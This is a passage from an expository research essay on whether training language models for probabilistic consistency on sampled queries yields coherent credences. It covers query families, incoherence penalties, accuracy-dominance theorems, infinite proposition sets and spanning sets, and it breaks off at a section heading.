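# Does training language models for probabilistic consistency on sampled queries yield coherent beliefs?

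## Credences, coherence and the queries used to test it

Probabilistic consistency training adjusts a language model so that the probabilities it gives to related statements fit together. A language model is a program that continues text by computing, from the passage so far, a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. People also use these models to forecast events such as election results or price rises, and the probabilities they get often contradict one another. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% at 0.40 and by at least 5% at 0.50, although any candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%.

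Consistency is an attractive training signal because checking it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For example, anyone can spot inconsistent probabilities in an election forecast before election day. But training covers only a tiny fraction of the questions a language can express, so the model might become consistent in general or only on the kinds of question it was trained on.

### Reading a probability from a model

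A credence, in what follows, is the probability a model gives to a proposition when someone asks for it in a stated way. The last part of the definition matters, because there are several ways to ask. Yuan and colleagues instruct the model to answer "yes" or "no", and take the probabilities it computes for those two tokens:

credence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model puts probability 0.57 on "Yes", 0.38 on "No" and 0.05 on other tokens, the credence is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.38) = 0.6. The alternative is to ask the model for a number. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) do this in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asking for four decimal places.

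Neither reading is a reliable measure of a model's credence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used both to measure how likely an open-weight reasoning model thought its own answers were to be right. The values were close to certainty whether the answers were right or wrong. When they instead sampled sixteen answers to each question and counted how many agreed, the values spread over the whole range. Simpler errors can also distort the measurement. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) had to discard a first run because one of the answer options, a Cyrillic letter, collided with the first token of the Russian word for "true" and inverted the answers. Andrews and Sarkar accordingly treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything worth calling its beliefs.

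Researchers normally ask each question in a fresh session, where the model cannot see the other questions or its answers to them. Andrews and Sarkar chose this arrangement because it resembles ordinary use, in which different people ask different things. It is also a harder test than asking all the questions in one conversation, where the model can look back at its earlier answer of 0.3 and reply 0.7 to the opposite question. Filbry, Melo and Gal found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) that violations are much rarer within a single conversation.

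In Matta and colleagues' model, a single probability distribution should account for all the answers, even those from separate conversations, because every question concerns the same world. This seems right as long as the conversations contain the same information. If one of them includes a fresh news headline, a different probability may be reasonable.

### Coherence and possible worlds

Take two propositions, A: "it rains on Saturday", and B: "the bus runs late on Saturday". Between them they allow four possible worlds. Give each world a weight, with no weight below zero and a total of 1:

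| World | A | B | A and B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, late bus | true | true | true | 0.2 |
| Rain, punctual bus | true | false | false | 0.3 |
| Dry, late bus | false | true | false | 0.1 |
| Dry, punctual bus | false | false | false | 0.4 |

The probability of a proposition is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. These weights give 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for "A and B". A set of credences is coherent if some choice of weights produces all of them at once.

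Suppose a model answers 0.5 for A (rain), 0.3 for B (a late bus) and 0.35 for "A and B". The world with rain and a late bus must then have weight 0.35. The two worlds with a late bus must have a total weight of 0.3, which leaves −0.05 for the one without rain. Weights can't be negative, so the answers are incoherent whatever happens on Saturday.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) states the same idea geometrically for any finite list of propositions. We can write each world as a string of ones and zeros for true and false. For the list (A, B, "A and B") the four worlds are (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). The coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of these points. They form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two coherent assignments stays inside it. In this example the set is a tetrahedron that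 fills one sixth of the unit cube, so three numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would be coherent about one time in six.

Adding "not A" to the list makes coherence much less likely, because the credence in "not A" must equal exactly 1 minus the credence in A. Very few real forecasters meet this condition. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that an election model isn't worthless just because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, and they use measures that increase smoothly with the size of the violation.

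The example also shows that coherence depends on which questions are included. Credences of 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B are coherent by themselves, and the violation appeared only with a third question. Adding questions can expose new violations but can't remove existing ones. A model that shows no violations on a few hundred questions may therefore still be incoherent on a larger set.

### The query families

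A query family is a pattern of related questions with a rule that the answers must obey. The notation c(A) means the credence in A.

The simplest coherence constraint concerns negation. Exactly one of A and not A is true, so c(A) + c(not A) = 1. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ask whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and separately whether half or less of it will be. If the second question said "less than half", it would leave out an even split, and the two answers could properly sum to less than 1. Credences must also sum to 1 across any set of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, such as the possible winners of a race.

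For conjunctions, probability theory fixes a range and not a value:

max(c(A) + c(B) − 1, 0) ≤ c(A and B) ≤ min(c(A), c(B))

If the credence in rain is 0.8 and the credence in a late bus is 0.7, the credence in both must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. It can't exceed 0.7 because the bus is late in every world where both happen. It can't be below 0.5 because 0.8 and 0.7 add up to 1.5, while the total weight of all worlds is only 1, so the worlds where both happen, which are counted twice in that sum, must have a weight of at least 0.5.

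A conditional question asks how likely B is on the supposition that A is true, written c(B given A). To answer it, one discards the worlds where A is false and rescales the weights of the rest to total 1. This gives the product rule, c(A) × c(B given A) = c(A and B). In the table, rain has a credence of 0.5 and rain with a late bus has 0.2, so a late bus given rain has 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Unlike the other rules, this one multiplies credences, so the average of two sets of answers that obey it can break it.

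An event cannot be less likely to happen by a later deadline than by an earlier one, since a bridge that opens by June has also opened by December. Fluri and colleagues test a related rule with quantities that can change in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest.

The other temporal rule concerns changes of mind. Today's credence must equal the credence one expects to hold later, averaged over what one might learn in between. Suppose that Friday's forecast is equally likely to raise the credence in rain to 0.8 or to lower it to 0.2. Then today's credence has to be 0.5. A forecaster who expects on balance to move upward should have moved already. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, write it as

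E[later credence − present credence | present credence = p] = 0, for every p

where E stands for the expected value. The logic of time and chance in *Time, Chance, and Action* (2013) yields the same equality as a theorem. No single question can reveal a violation, since a jump from 0.5 to 0.8 may be the right response to good evidence. He and colleagues therefore look for a pattern over many questions.

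Paleka and colleagues use a version that needs no waiting. They ask for c(A), c(Q), c(A given Q) and c(A given not Q), and check that

c(A) = c(A given Q) × c(Q) + c(A given not Q) × (1 − c(Q))

With Q as "Friday's forecast predicts rain", the numbers above give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. A model can pass this check and still fail to raise its credence to 0.8 when it is given a forecast of rain.

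Paraphrases form a fifth family. Two wordings of one proposition are true in the same worlds, so they must receive the same credence. Fluri and colleagues ask whether the Cavendish banana's share of global exports will fall below 50% by 2035, and then whether its contribution to worldwide exports will drop under 50% before that year. These may not be exact paraphrases, since "by" and "before" can differ by a year. Dragonevskiy extends the rule to answer formats, so that a yes/no question and a true/false question about one proposition should yield the same credence. Any difference between the two is called the cross-format gap. One possible objection is that style in a model's training text may be evidence about who is writing, and hence about what they would assert. Dragonevskiy answers that a user picks the phrasing freely, and the choice carries no information about whether the proposition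 is true.

Any one of these families of checks is easy to satisfy. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. The same forecaster fails when asked for each candidate's chance of winning a three-way race, because the answers sum to 1.5 instead of 1.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that reduce a quantity known as the loss. An incoherence penalty is a loss that grows with the violation of a family's rule. For negation, Yuan and colleagues use

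penalty = (c(A) + c(not A) − 1)²

Credences of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not A incur a squared penalty of 0.04, while 0.7 and 0.3 incur none. Dragonevskiy instead uses |c(A) + c(not A) − 1|/2, which gives 0.1 for the first pair. This is the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee if the two credences were prices. The gradient of the squared penalty shrinks with the violation, whereas that of the absolute value stays the same size until the violation reaches zero. When the rule is an inequality, Yuan and colleagues penalise only the amount by which the credences violate it.

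Neither formula contains a truth value. Both push the two credences down equally, from 0.7 and 0.5 towards 0.6 and 0.4, even if 0.7 was better founded and only 0.5 needed to change.

### How far the effect might spread

A proposition is probed if it appears in the training questions and unprobed otherwise. Training changes parameters that the model also uses to answer every other question, so it is likely to affect credences in unprobed propositions too. Whether it makes those credences more or less coherent is an empirical question. Fluri and colleagues raised this issue in 2023, arguing that because people can train against only a finite number of checks, it matters a great deal whether improvement on one check improves or degrades performance on the rest.

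"Spread" can mean more or less, however. Suppose a model has trained on pairs such as "the Nile is longer than the Danube" and "it is not the case that the Nile is longer than the Danube". One can then test it at increasing distances from the training questions:

1. New instances of the trained pattern. The same sentence frame with the Volga and the Rhine shows whether the model has merely memorised particular pairs.
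2. New wordings. Dragonevskiy replaced the trained Russian phrase for "it is not the case that" with one meaning "it is false that", to find out whether the effect depended on a particular string of words.
3. New patterns over the same vocabulary. If the Nile is longer than the Danube, and the Danube longer than the Rhine, then the Nile is longer than the Rhine. A model that has learned only to make two answers sum to 1 gets no direct help here.
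4. New subject matter. Rivers give way to court cases or drug trials, and neither the words nor the facts overlap with the training questions.

Success on questions close to the training questions is weak evidence about performance on anything further from them. Dragonevskiy concedes that the held-out test statements came from the same families of templates as the training statements, so the first of these steps is small. The strong reading of "coherent beliefs" requires the third and fourth steps.

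### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is how close credences are to the facts, and it is usually measured with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event that doesn't occur and 0.9 to one that does, for a total score of 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37. The Brier score rewards sincerity. Someone whose real credence is 0.6 expects a score of 0.24 if they report 0.6, and a slightly worse 0.2425 if they report 0.65.

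Perfectly coherent credences can still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. This forecaster's credences put all their weight on one world, so they obey every rule above, on any list of questions. Dragonevskiy gives the similar example of a coherent flat-earther. Consistency checks cannot detect such errors, which show up only when the credences are compared with the facts.

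Calibration is a separate property from coherence. A forecaster is calibrated if 70% of the propositions given a credence of 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other value. Matta and colleagues observe that a forecaster can achieve this by giving every answer the same credence, equal to the overall share of answers that are right. If forty of a hundred statements are true, a credence of 0.4 in each is perfectly calibrated. But if the hundred include ten statements and their ten negations, the credences in each of those pairs sum to 0.8 rather than 1. The forecaster has also not distinguished any true statement from a false one.

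Coherence is still relevant to accuracy. Predd and colleagues prove that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a better total score in every possible world.

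## Why incoherent credences are less accurate, and how far that result reaches

One set of credences dominates another if its total score is better in every possible world. A forecaster who holds the worse set doesn't have to wait for the facts to know that the other will score better. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, proved the link between incoherence and dominance for the Brier score in 1974, and Predd and colleagues extended it to a much wider class of scores. Their theorem covers any finite list of propositions and has two parts:

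1. If a set of credences is incoherent, some coherent set dominates it.
2. If a set of credences is coherent, every other set scores worse in at least one world.

Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.6 to A and 0.6 to not A. The two should sum to 1, and the nearest pair that does is 0.5 and 0.5.

| Credences in A and not A | Total score if A is true | Total score if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
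| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The repair improves the total by 0.02 whether A is true or false, but it doesn't improve both credences. If A is true, the score for A gets worse, from 0.16 to 0.25. The total improves only because the score for not A falls from 0.36 to 0.25. In that case, a user who asked only about A would have got a more accurate credence from the incoherent model.

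### Why the nearest coherent credences score better

The proof for the Brier score is geometric. The model's credences are represented as a point q, with one coordinate for each proposition, and each world as a point w of ones and zeros. The total Brier score is the squared distance |q − w|². Every world belongs to the coherent set, since someone certain of all the facts in w would be coherent.

Let p be the point of the coherent set nearest to q, known as the projection of q onto the set. Draw one line from p to q and another from p to some world w. If the angle between them were less than 90 degrees, a short enough step from p towards w would end closer to q than p is. The set is convex, so that step would stay inside it, and p would not be the nearest point after all. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

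|q − w|² ≥ |p − w|² + |q − p|²

The left side is the total score before the repair, and |p − w|² is the total score after it, so moving to p improves the score in every world by at least |q − p|². In the example, |q − p|² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the gain is exactly that much because the angle is 90 degrees in both worlds.

The gain in accuracy can also be much larger in some worlds than in others. Predd and colleagues discuss a forecaster who gives 0.95 to an event E and 0.55 to an event F, although E cannot happen without F. The nearest coherent credences are 0.75 for both events, a squared distance of 0.08 away. Switching to them reduces the total squared error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only F happens.

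The second part of the theorem holds because, for any coherent credences, there is a weighting of the worlds under which each credence is the average truth value of its proposition. The average is the number with the smallest mean squared error, so any other set of credences has a worse average score under that weighting and must score worse in at least one world. The same reasoning shows that no repair can guarantee a gain larger than |q − p|². Under the weighting that produces p, moving from q to p gains exactly that much on average, and no other move gains more.

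Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, use this guaranteed gain as a measure of incoherence. For a proposition and its negation it equals

(c(A) + c(not A) − 1)² / 2

under the ordinary Brier score. This is half the squared penalty that Yuan and colleagues use in training, so for this query family the penalty has a direct interpretation in terms of accuracy: it is twice the improvement that the model could have had for certain.

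### The choice of score

The theorem holds for any score that is additive, continuous and strictly proper. An additive score sums a separate penalty for each proposition. Under a strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, a forecaster expects to score worse by reporting anything other than their real credence. To prove the general version, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a measure of the gap between two points that is built from a convex function. The nearest point then satisfies the same kind of inequality.

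One example is the logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Changing the credences in a claim and its negation from 0.6 each to 0.5 each lowers the total penalty from about 1.43 to 1.39, whether the claim is true or false. This score is more sensitive near certainty than the Brier score. By Hess and Levine's measure, credences of 0.98 and 0.06 are about seven times as incoherent as credences of 0.52 and 0.52, although both pairs sum to 1.04.

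Without strict propriety, the theorem can fail. Suppose the penalty for each credence is its absolute difference from the truth value. For credences in A and not A, the total penalty if A is true and the total penalty if A is false always add up to 2. Lowering one raises the other, so no pair of credences dominates any other pair, coherent or not.

The share of correct yes/no answers isn't strictly proper either, because it ignores how far a credence is from 0.5. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to one wording of a false statement and 0.2 to another. Projection moves both to 0.55. The total Brier score improves from 0.85 to 0.605, but the number of answers on the right side of 0.5 drops from one to none. A similar effect may explain why Dragonevskiy found somewhat lower accuracy on differently worded versions of the same question after projecting a model's answers.

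The result also depends on the answers being probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) covers the case of someone who either believes or doesn't believe each proposition, and who scores points for true beliefs and loses more points for false ones. Suppose a true belief scores 1 and a false one loses 2. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose scores 99 − 2 = 97, whichever ticket wins. These beliefs can't all be true, but dropping any one would lower the score unless that ticket won. So the accuracy argument supports training a model for coherence among probabilities more than it supports training for strict logical consistency among yes/no answers.

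### Objections to the accuracy argument

Philosophers use the theorem to defend probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such arguments combine conditions on the measure of epistemic value with a principle from decision theory. In this argument, the principle is that choosing an option is irrational when another is better in every possible world. Critics have questioned both the conditions and the principle.

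Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson argue in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* that the history of science is full of cases in which the standard accuracy scores misjudge epistemic value, and that accuracy therefore can't be the only thing that makes a belief valuable. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive all the norms of belief from accuracy. It matters less for consistency training, where the claim at issue is only that coherent forecasts are more accurate. People can want accurate forecasts without thinking that accuracy is all that matters.

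The mathematical argument works only if every relevant world obeys classical logic, and Dethier argues in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic* that a concern for truth alone doesn't justify this restriction. If a world in which A and not A were both true counted as relevant, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would have an inaccuracy of 0.32 there, lower than the 0.50 of the "repaired" credences. For a question such as whether the Nile is longer than the Danube, it seems safe to leave that world out. Vague statements are harder, since someone might reasonably hold that a man of middling height is neither tall nor not tall. Testers who use the rules in the query families also assume classical logic.

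Another difficulty is that forecasts can affect the facts. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a bank staying solvent and 0.3 to it failing. The nearest coherent credences are 0.8 and 0.2, which improve the total score from 0.10 to 0.08 if the bank survives and from 1.30 to 1.28 if it fails. But if publishing the lower figure for solvency sets off a run that makes the bank fail, the score goes from 0.10 to 1.28. Dominance compares two sets of credences within each world and does not account for the possibility that adopting one of them changes which world is actual. Carr (2019) holds that accuracy-based justifications of probabilism succeed only within a "nonconsequentialist" theory of epistemic decisions, roughly one that does not judge credences by the effects of holding them. The objection matters little for forecasts about rivers, but more for those about elections and markets if many people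 act on a model's forecasts.

A more familiar objection is that nobody can be fully coherent. Coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however complicated, so a coherent model would have to recognise every theorem of logic it was asked about. If only perfect coherence improved accuracy, the accuracy theorem would have little bearing on real models. The usual reply, which is partly correct, is that approximate coherence is also worth having.

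### Partial repair

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. One is to move part of the way along the straight line towards the nearest coherent credences. In the first example, stopping halfway, at 0.55 and 0.55, gives a total score of 0.505 in both worlds, which is three-quarters of the full improvement. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, describes a related argument from Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* that some such moves also reduce the profit a bettor could guarantee from the forecaster. Konek thinks the argument needs a small modification.

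However, a less incoherent set of credences isn't always more accurate than a more incoherent one. Credences of 0.9 in A and 0.12 in not A sum to 1.02, which is much closer to coherence than 0.6 in each. But if A is false, the first pair has a total squared error of about 1.58, compared with 0.52 for the second. De Bona and Staffel describe the aims of accuracy and coherence as compatible but not equivalent. A fall in measured incoherence during training is therefore not evidence of better accuracy unless one also knows how the credences moved.

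Dragonevskiy proves that the projection argument still works when credences are corrected to satisfy only some of the coherence rules. Let K be any closed convex set that contains the whole coherent set, such as all assignments in which c(A) and c(not A) sum to 1, whatever the other credences are. The proof above needed only a convex set that contains every world, and K meets that condition. Projecting q onto K therefore improves the total Brier score in every world by at least the squared distance moved. The same inequality holds with any coherent assignment in place of w, so the projection never moves the credences further from any coherent assignment.

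This result covers negation, paraphrase, deadlines and the limits on conjunctions, since each of those rules defines a convex set. The product rule for conditional questions doesn't, so the result doesn't apply to it.

The guarantee applies to the total, and individual checks can still get worse. Add a paraphrase of A to the original example, and suppose that the model gives it 0.6 as well but that nobody has included it among the probed propositions:

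| | A | not A | Paraphrase of A | Total score if A is true | Total score if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| After repairing negation only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Nearest fully coherent credences | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.653 | 0.853 |

The repair improves the total score over all three propositions in both worlds, and it reduces the squared distance to the coherent set from about 0.027 to 0.007. But the credences in A and its paraphrase, which were equal before the repair, as they should be, now differ by 0.1. A tester who looked only at paraphrases would therefore conclude that the repair had made the model less coherent.

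Repairing the paraphrase violation next would give 0.55, 0.5 and 0.55, which slightly violates the negation rule again. Alternating the two repairs brings the credences closer to the fully coherent ones in the last row, but this only works if someone knows about the paraphrase. Overall accuracy can therefore improve even when a new violation appears in an unprobed family, so a test of whether coherence has spread has to measure violations and accuracy separately.

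### From the theorem to training

The theorem establishes that some set of credences dominates the old one, but not that an incoherence penalty will lead training to such a set. It therefore doesn't follow that the penalty must make a model more accurate.

Most coherent assignments don't dominate the model's original credences. If the model gives 0.6 to both A and not A, the only coherent pairs that dominate its credences are those with a credence in A between about 0.49 and 0.51. Keeping 0.6 for A and lowering not A to 0.4 would satisfy the negation rule, but if A were false, the model's total score would worsen from 0.52 to 0.72.

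Gradient descent, the standard method of reducing a loss in small steps, may not find the right pair. If it could change the credences directly, the squared penalty would lower both equally, taking them straight to the projection. But a model computes a yes/no credence from the difference between its internal scores for "Yes" and "No". The curve that turns this difference into a probability is steep near 0.5 and flat near 0 and 1, so the same change in the scores changes a confident credence less.

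In the bank example, the credences are 0.9 in survival and 0.3 in failure. If training could adjust the two internal differences independently in very small steps, the lower credence would at first move more than five times as fast as the higher one. The credences would end near 0.84 and 0.16, whereas the projection is 0.8 and 0.2. These final credences would be coherent, but if the bank failed they would score about 1.4, which is worse than the original 1.30.

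In a real model the answers share parameters, so training can't adjust them independently. Suppose that making the credences in A and not A coherent reduces their total squared error by 0.02, but also lowers the credences in two unrelated true statements from 0.9 to 0.85. The squared error for each of those statements rises from 0.01 to 0.0225, adding 0.025 in total, so the model becomes less accurate overall. Dragonevskiy's proof covers unprobed propositions only on the assumption that their credences don't change.

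Dragonevskiy concludes from the projection result that a penalty on incoherence "does not trade off against proper-score accuracy at the optimum". This is true at the optimum, because a model that knew every answer would have a perfect Brier score and no incoherence penalty. But the two losses can conflict before training reaches that point. If A is true and the model gives 0.6 to both A and not A, raising its credence in A would improve accuracy, while the penalty pushes that credence down. The penalty alone is zero for any coherent assignment, however inaccurate. Half of Dragonevskiy's first training runs collapsed when nothing tied the probed credences to known truths.

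*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives a more general reason for caution by arguing that dominance results concern only credences, not the processes that produce them. A thinker with limited resources has to change how it forms judgments to become more coherent, and the new method may be less accurate.

One of the paper's examples compares two methods for judging which of two cities is larger. The simpler method goes through a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, from most to least reliable, and stops at the first clue that favours one city. Its verdicts never form a cycle. The more careful method continues until one city is ahead by two clues. It uses more evidence, but it can judge A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A, because each comparison may stop at a different point in the list. The paper doesn't test the two methods against each other,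 but it argues that the careful one is probably more accurate, citing research in which simply counting all the clues performs well.

Both claims can be true. When the careful method produces a cycle of judgments, some coherent credences would score better in every world. But a thinker who avoided cycles by going back to the simple method would not necessarily arrive at those credences. A language model penalised for cyclic comparisons could in principle also avoid cycles by learning to rely on a single crude clue. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this.

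### Infinite lists of propositions

The theorem so far covers only finite lists of propositions, but a language can express infinitely many. Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, shows that half of the theorem also holds for infinite lists that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the credences on such a list are incoherent, some coherent set scores at least as well in every world and better in at least one. If the original total score is finite in every world, the coherent set scores better in every world.

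The other half of the result, that coherent credences are never dominated, can fail when there are infinitely many propositions. Adapting one of Kelley's examples, take the propositions "at least N great earthquakes will occur before 2100" for N = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give each a credence of 1/√(N + 1). These credences are coherent, and they start at 1, 0.71 and 0.58 and shrink towards zero. Suppose the true number is 40. Then every proposition from N = 41 onwards is false, and together they add 1/42 + 1/43 + 1/44 and so on to the Brier score, a sum that grows without limit. The total score is infinite, as it would be for any other true number. A forecaster who was certain of exactly 17 earthquakes would be wrong about only 23 propositions and would score 23, and their score would be finite for any other true number too. This forecaster's credences therefore dominate the first set, although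 both sets are coherent.

This problem seems to come from adding up infinitely many equally weighted errors, and it doesn't support the dogmatist's credences. Kelley cites a result by James Walsh that restores the full theorem for the Brier score when each proposition on the list counts half as much as the one before. A weighting like this is natural for a language model, since people ask some questions far more often than others.

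Two tests of coherence that agree on finite lists of forecasts can also disagree on infinite ones. De Finetti showed that credences which avoid domination under the Brier score are the same as those which, treated as prices, never expose the forecaster to a certain loss. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) examine combinations of infinitely many forecasts in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*. Suppose a lottery has infinitely many tickets and exactly one winner, and a forecaster gives each ticket a credence of 0. On any finite list of tickets these credences are coherent, because the winner may be elsewhere. But a bettor who could buy every ticket at that price would pay nothing and be certain to win the prize, so the forecaster would be certain to lose. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's total is 1 whichever ticket wins, and no rival set of credences does better in every world.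 Any rival with a finite score must give credences that shrink towards zero along the list, so when a late enough ticket wins, the rival gains almost nothing from its credence in that ticket and is still penalised for its credences in earlier ones.

No test of a real model involves infinitely many questions, so these cases matter mainly as a check on how general the theorem is. But Kelley notes that if credences on an infinite list are incoherent, they are already incoherent on some finite part of it. This matters in practice because it means a finite set of questions can always expose an incoherent model, though the proof doesn't show how many questions are needed or which ones to ask.

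## Which queries would settle all the others

Consistency training relies on a limited set of questions to settle all the others. This could work through a short list of rules that guarantee coherence wherever a model obeys them, or through a spanning set, a list of propositions whose coherent credences fix the coherent credence of every other proposition in the same language. Both exist, but they help much less in training than they first appear to.

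### Rules that guarantee coherence

Start with some basic propositions, such as A (rain on Saturday) and B (a late bus), and consider everything one can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". Credences between 0 and 1 in all these propositions are coherent if they obey four rules:

1. A proposition that is true in every world has a credence of 1.
2. A proposition that is true in no world has a credence of 0.
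3. Propositions that are true in exactly the same worlds have the same credence.
4. For every pair of propositions, c(A) + c(B) = c(A or B) + c(A and B).

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) lists the equality in rule 4 among the properties of any probability on sentences. It holds because, on each side, worlds where both propositions are true count twice and worlds where only one is true count once.

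To see why the four rules are sufficient, take the propositions that each describe one world completely: "rain and a late bus", "rain and a punctual bus", and so on. No two can be true together, so by rules 2 and 4 the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of their credences. Joining all four with "or" gives a proposition that is true in every world, so the four credences add up to 1 and can serve as weights. Any other proposition that could be true is equivalent to some of these descriptions joined with "or". Its credence is therefore the total weight of the worlds where it is true, which is what coherence requires.

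Without Rule 2, a model could give every sentence a credence of 1 and still satisfy the other three rules, since 1 + 1 = 1 + 1. The negation constraint also depends on Rule 2, because "A and not A" is true in no world and "A or not A" is true in all of them. *Logical Induction* (2016), which constructs probabilities for mathematical statements, uses a similar list that Gaifman published in 1964: provable sentences get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and when two sentences exclude each other, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of their credences.

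Requiring only that the credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1 is a much weaker constraint. There are 16 propositions about the rain and the bus, if propositions true in the same worlds count as one, and they form eight such pairs. Once the certain proposition has a credence of 1, seven credences are still free, whereas coherence leaves only three. A model could give 0.5 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. It could also give 0.9 to rain with a late bus and 0.1 to the negation of that, which would make its credence in rain with a late bus higher than its credence in rain.

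So a short, complete list of rules exists, but the rules have too many instances to check them all. Rule 4 applies to every pair of propositions, and from 20 basic propositions one can build 2^1,048,576 different ones, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

### Propositions that fix the rest

Far fewer credences than that determine a coherent assignment. In the rain example, three fix all 16. If the credences are 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.2 in "A and B", then the credence in "A or B" must be 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6, in "neither" 0.4, and in "exactly one" 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

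The same method, known as inclusion and exclusion, works for any number of basic propositions. With three of them,

c(A or B or C) = c(A) + c(B) + c(C) − c(A and B) − c(A and C) − c(B and C) + c(A and B and C)

Adding the single credences counts the overlaps more than once, subtracting the pairs removes too much, and adding the triple corrects for this. In general, n basic propositions have 2^n − 1 conjunctions of one or more members, and coherent credences in all of these determine all the others. For n = 20 that means 1,048,575 credences, whereas Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers in their whole study of fifteen models.

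Hess and Levine give an exact condition for one credence to follow from others. Each proposition can be written as a row of ones and zeros, with one entry for each world. The credence in an unasked proposition is fixed if its row is a weighted sum of the rows of the asked propositions and a row of ones. With the worlds in the same order as before, the row for "A or B", (1,1,1,0), equals the row for A, (1,1,0,0), plus the row for B, (1,0,1,0), minus the row for "A and B", (1,0,0,0).

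The converse also holds if some distribution that gives every world a positive weight would produce the stated credences. It can fail when credences are extreme. For example, someone who gives rain a credence of 0 must also give 0 to rain with a late bus, even though the row for the conjunction is not a weighted sum of the others. If a model were certain about all 20 basic propositions, those 20 credences would fix all the others.

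For less confident models, the condition implies that an ordinary questionnaire settles little. If a model is asked about 20 independent propositions one at a time, its answers fix only its credences in those propositions, their negations, and the certain and impossible propositions, 42 in all. Andrews and Sarkar's largest set of questions concerns a stock's returns on four days, with each return falling in one of four ranges. That allows 256 outcomes, so a spanning set would need 255 questions. They ask 248, but many of these overlap. By Hess and Levine's condition, coherent answers to 53 of them would fix the other 195 and leave 202 dimensions of the distribution undetermined.

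Logical relations between the basic propositions rule out worlds, which can greatly reduce the number of credences needed for spanning. Suppose the 20 propositions are that a bridge will open by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on to 2046. Then there are only 21 possible worlds, one for each opening year and one for no opening in that period, and 20 credences settle all the others. Hess and Levine give the example of a meteorologist who forecasts a 40% chance of rain and a 70% chance of clouds. Since rain requires clouds, these forecasts imply a 30% chance of clouds without rain.

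### Intervals from linear programming

If the questions don't span, coherence usually restricts an unasked credence to an interval, as in the rule for conjunctions. Working with the weights of the worlds gives such an interval for any proposition. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to A and 0.7 to B, and call the weights of the four worlds w₁ (both true), w₂ (only A), w₃ (only B) and w₄ (neither). None of them can be negative, and

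w₁ + w₂ = 0.6
w₁ + w₃ = 0.7
w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1

The credence in "A and B" is w₁. Since weights can't be negative, w₁ is at most 0.6 (because w₂ = 0.6 − w₁) and at least 0.3 (because w₄ = w₁ − 0.3). Finding the smallest and largest values of a sum under constraints like these is called linear programming, and standard software does it for problems far too large to solve by hand. Dragonevskiy notes that the method also works when a model states ranges instead of single numbers. It also detects incoherence, which occurs when no set of weights satisfies all the constraints.

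Asking more questions generally narrows the interval. If A, B and C each have a credence of 0.6, the conjunction of all three can have any credence from 0 to 0.6. Adding a credence of 0.4 for the conjunction of each pair narrows the range to between 0.2 and 0.4. But credences in single propositions constrain long conjunctions very little. If a model gives each of twenty propositions a credence of 0.95, it can give their conjunction any credence from 0 to 0.95 without contradicting those answers.

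### Why a spanning set is not enough

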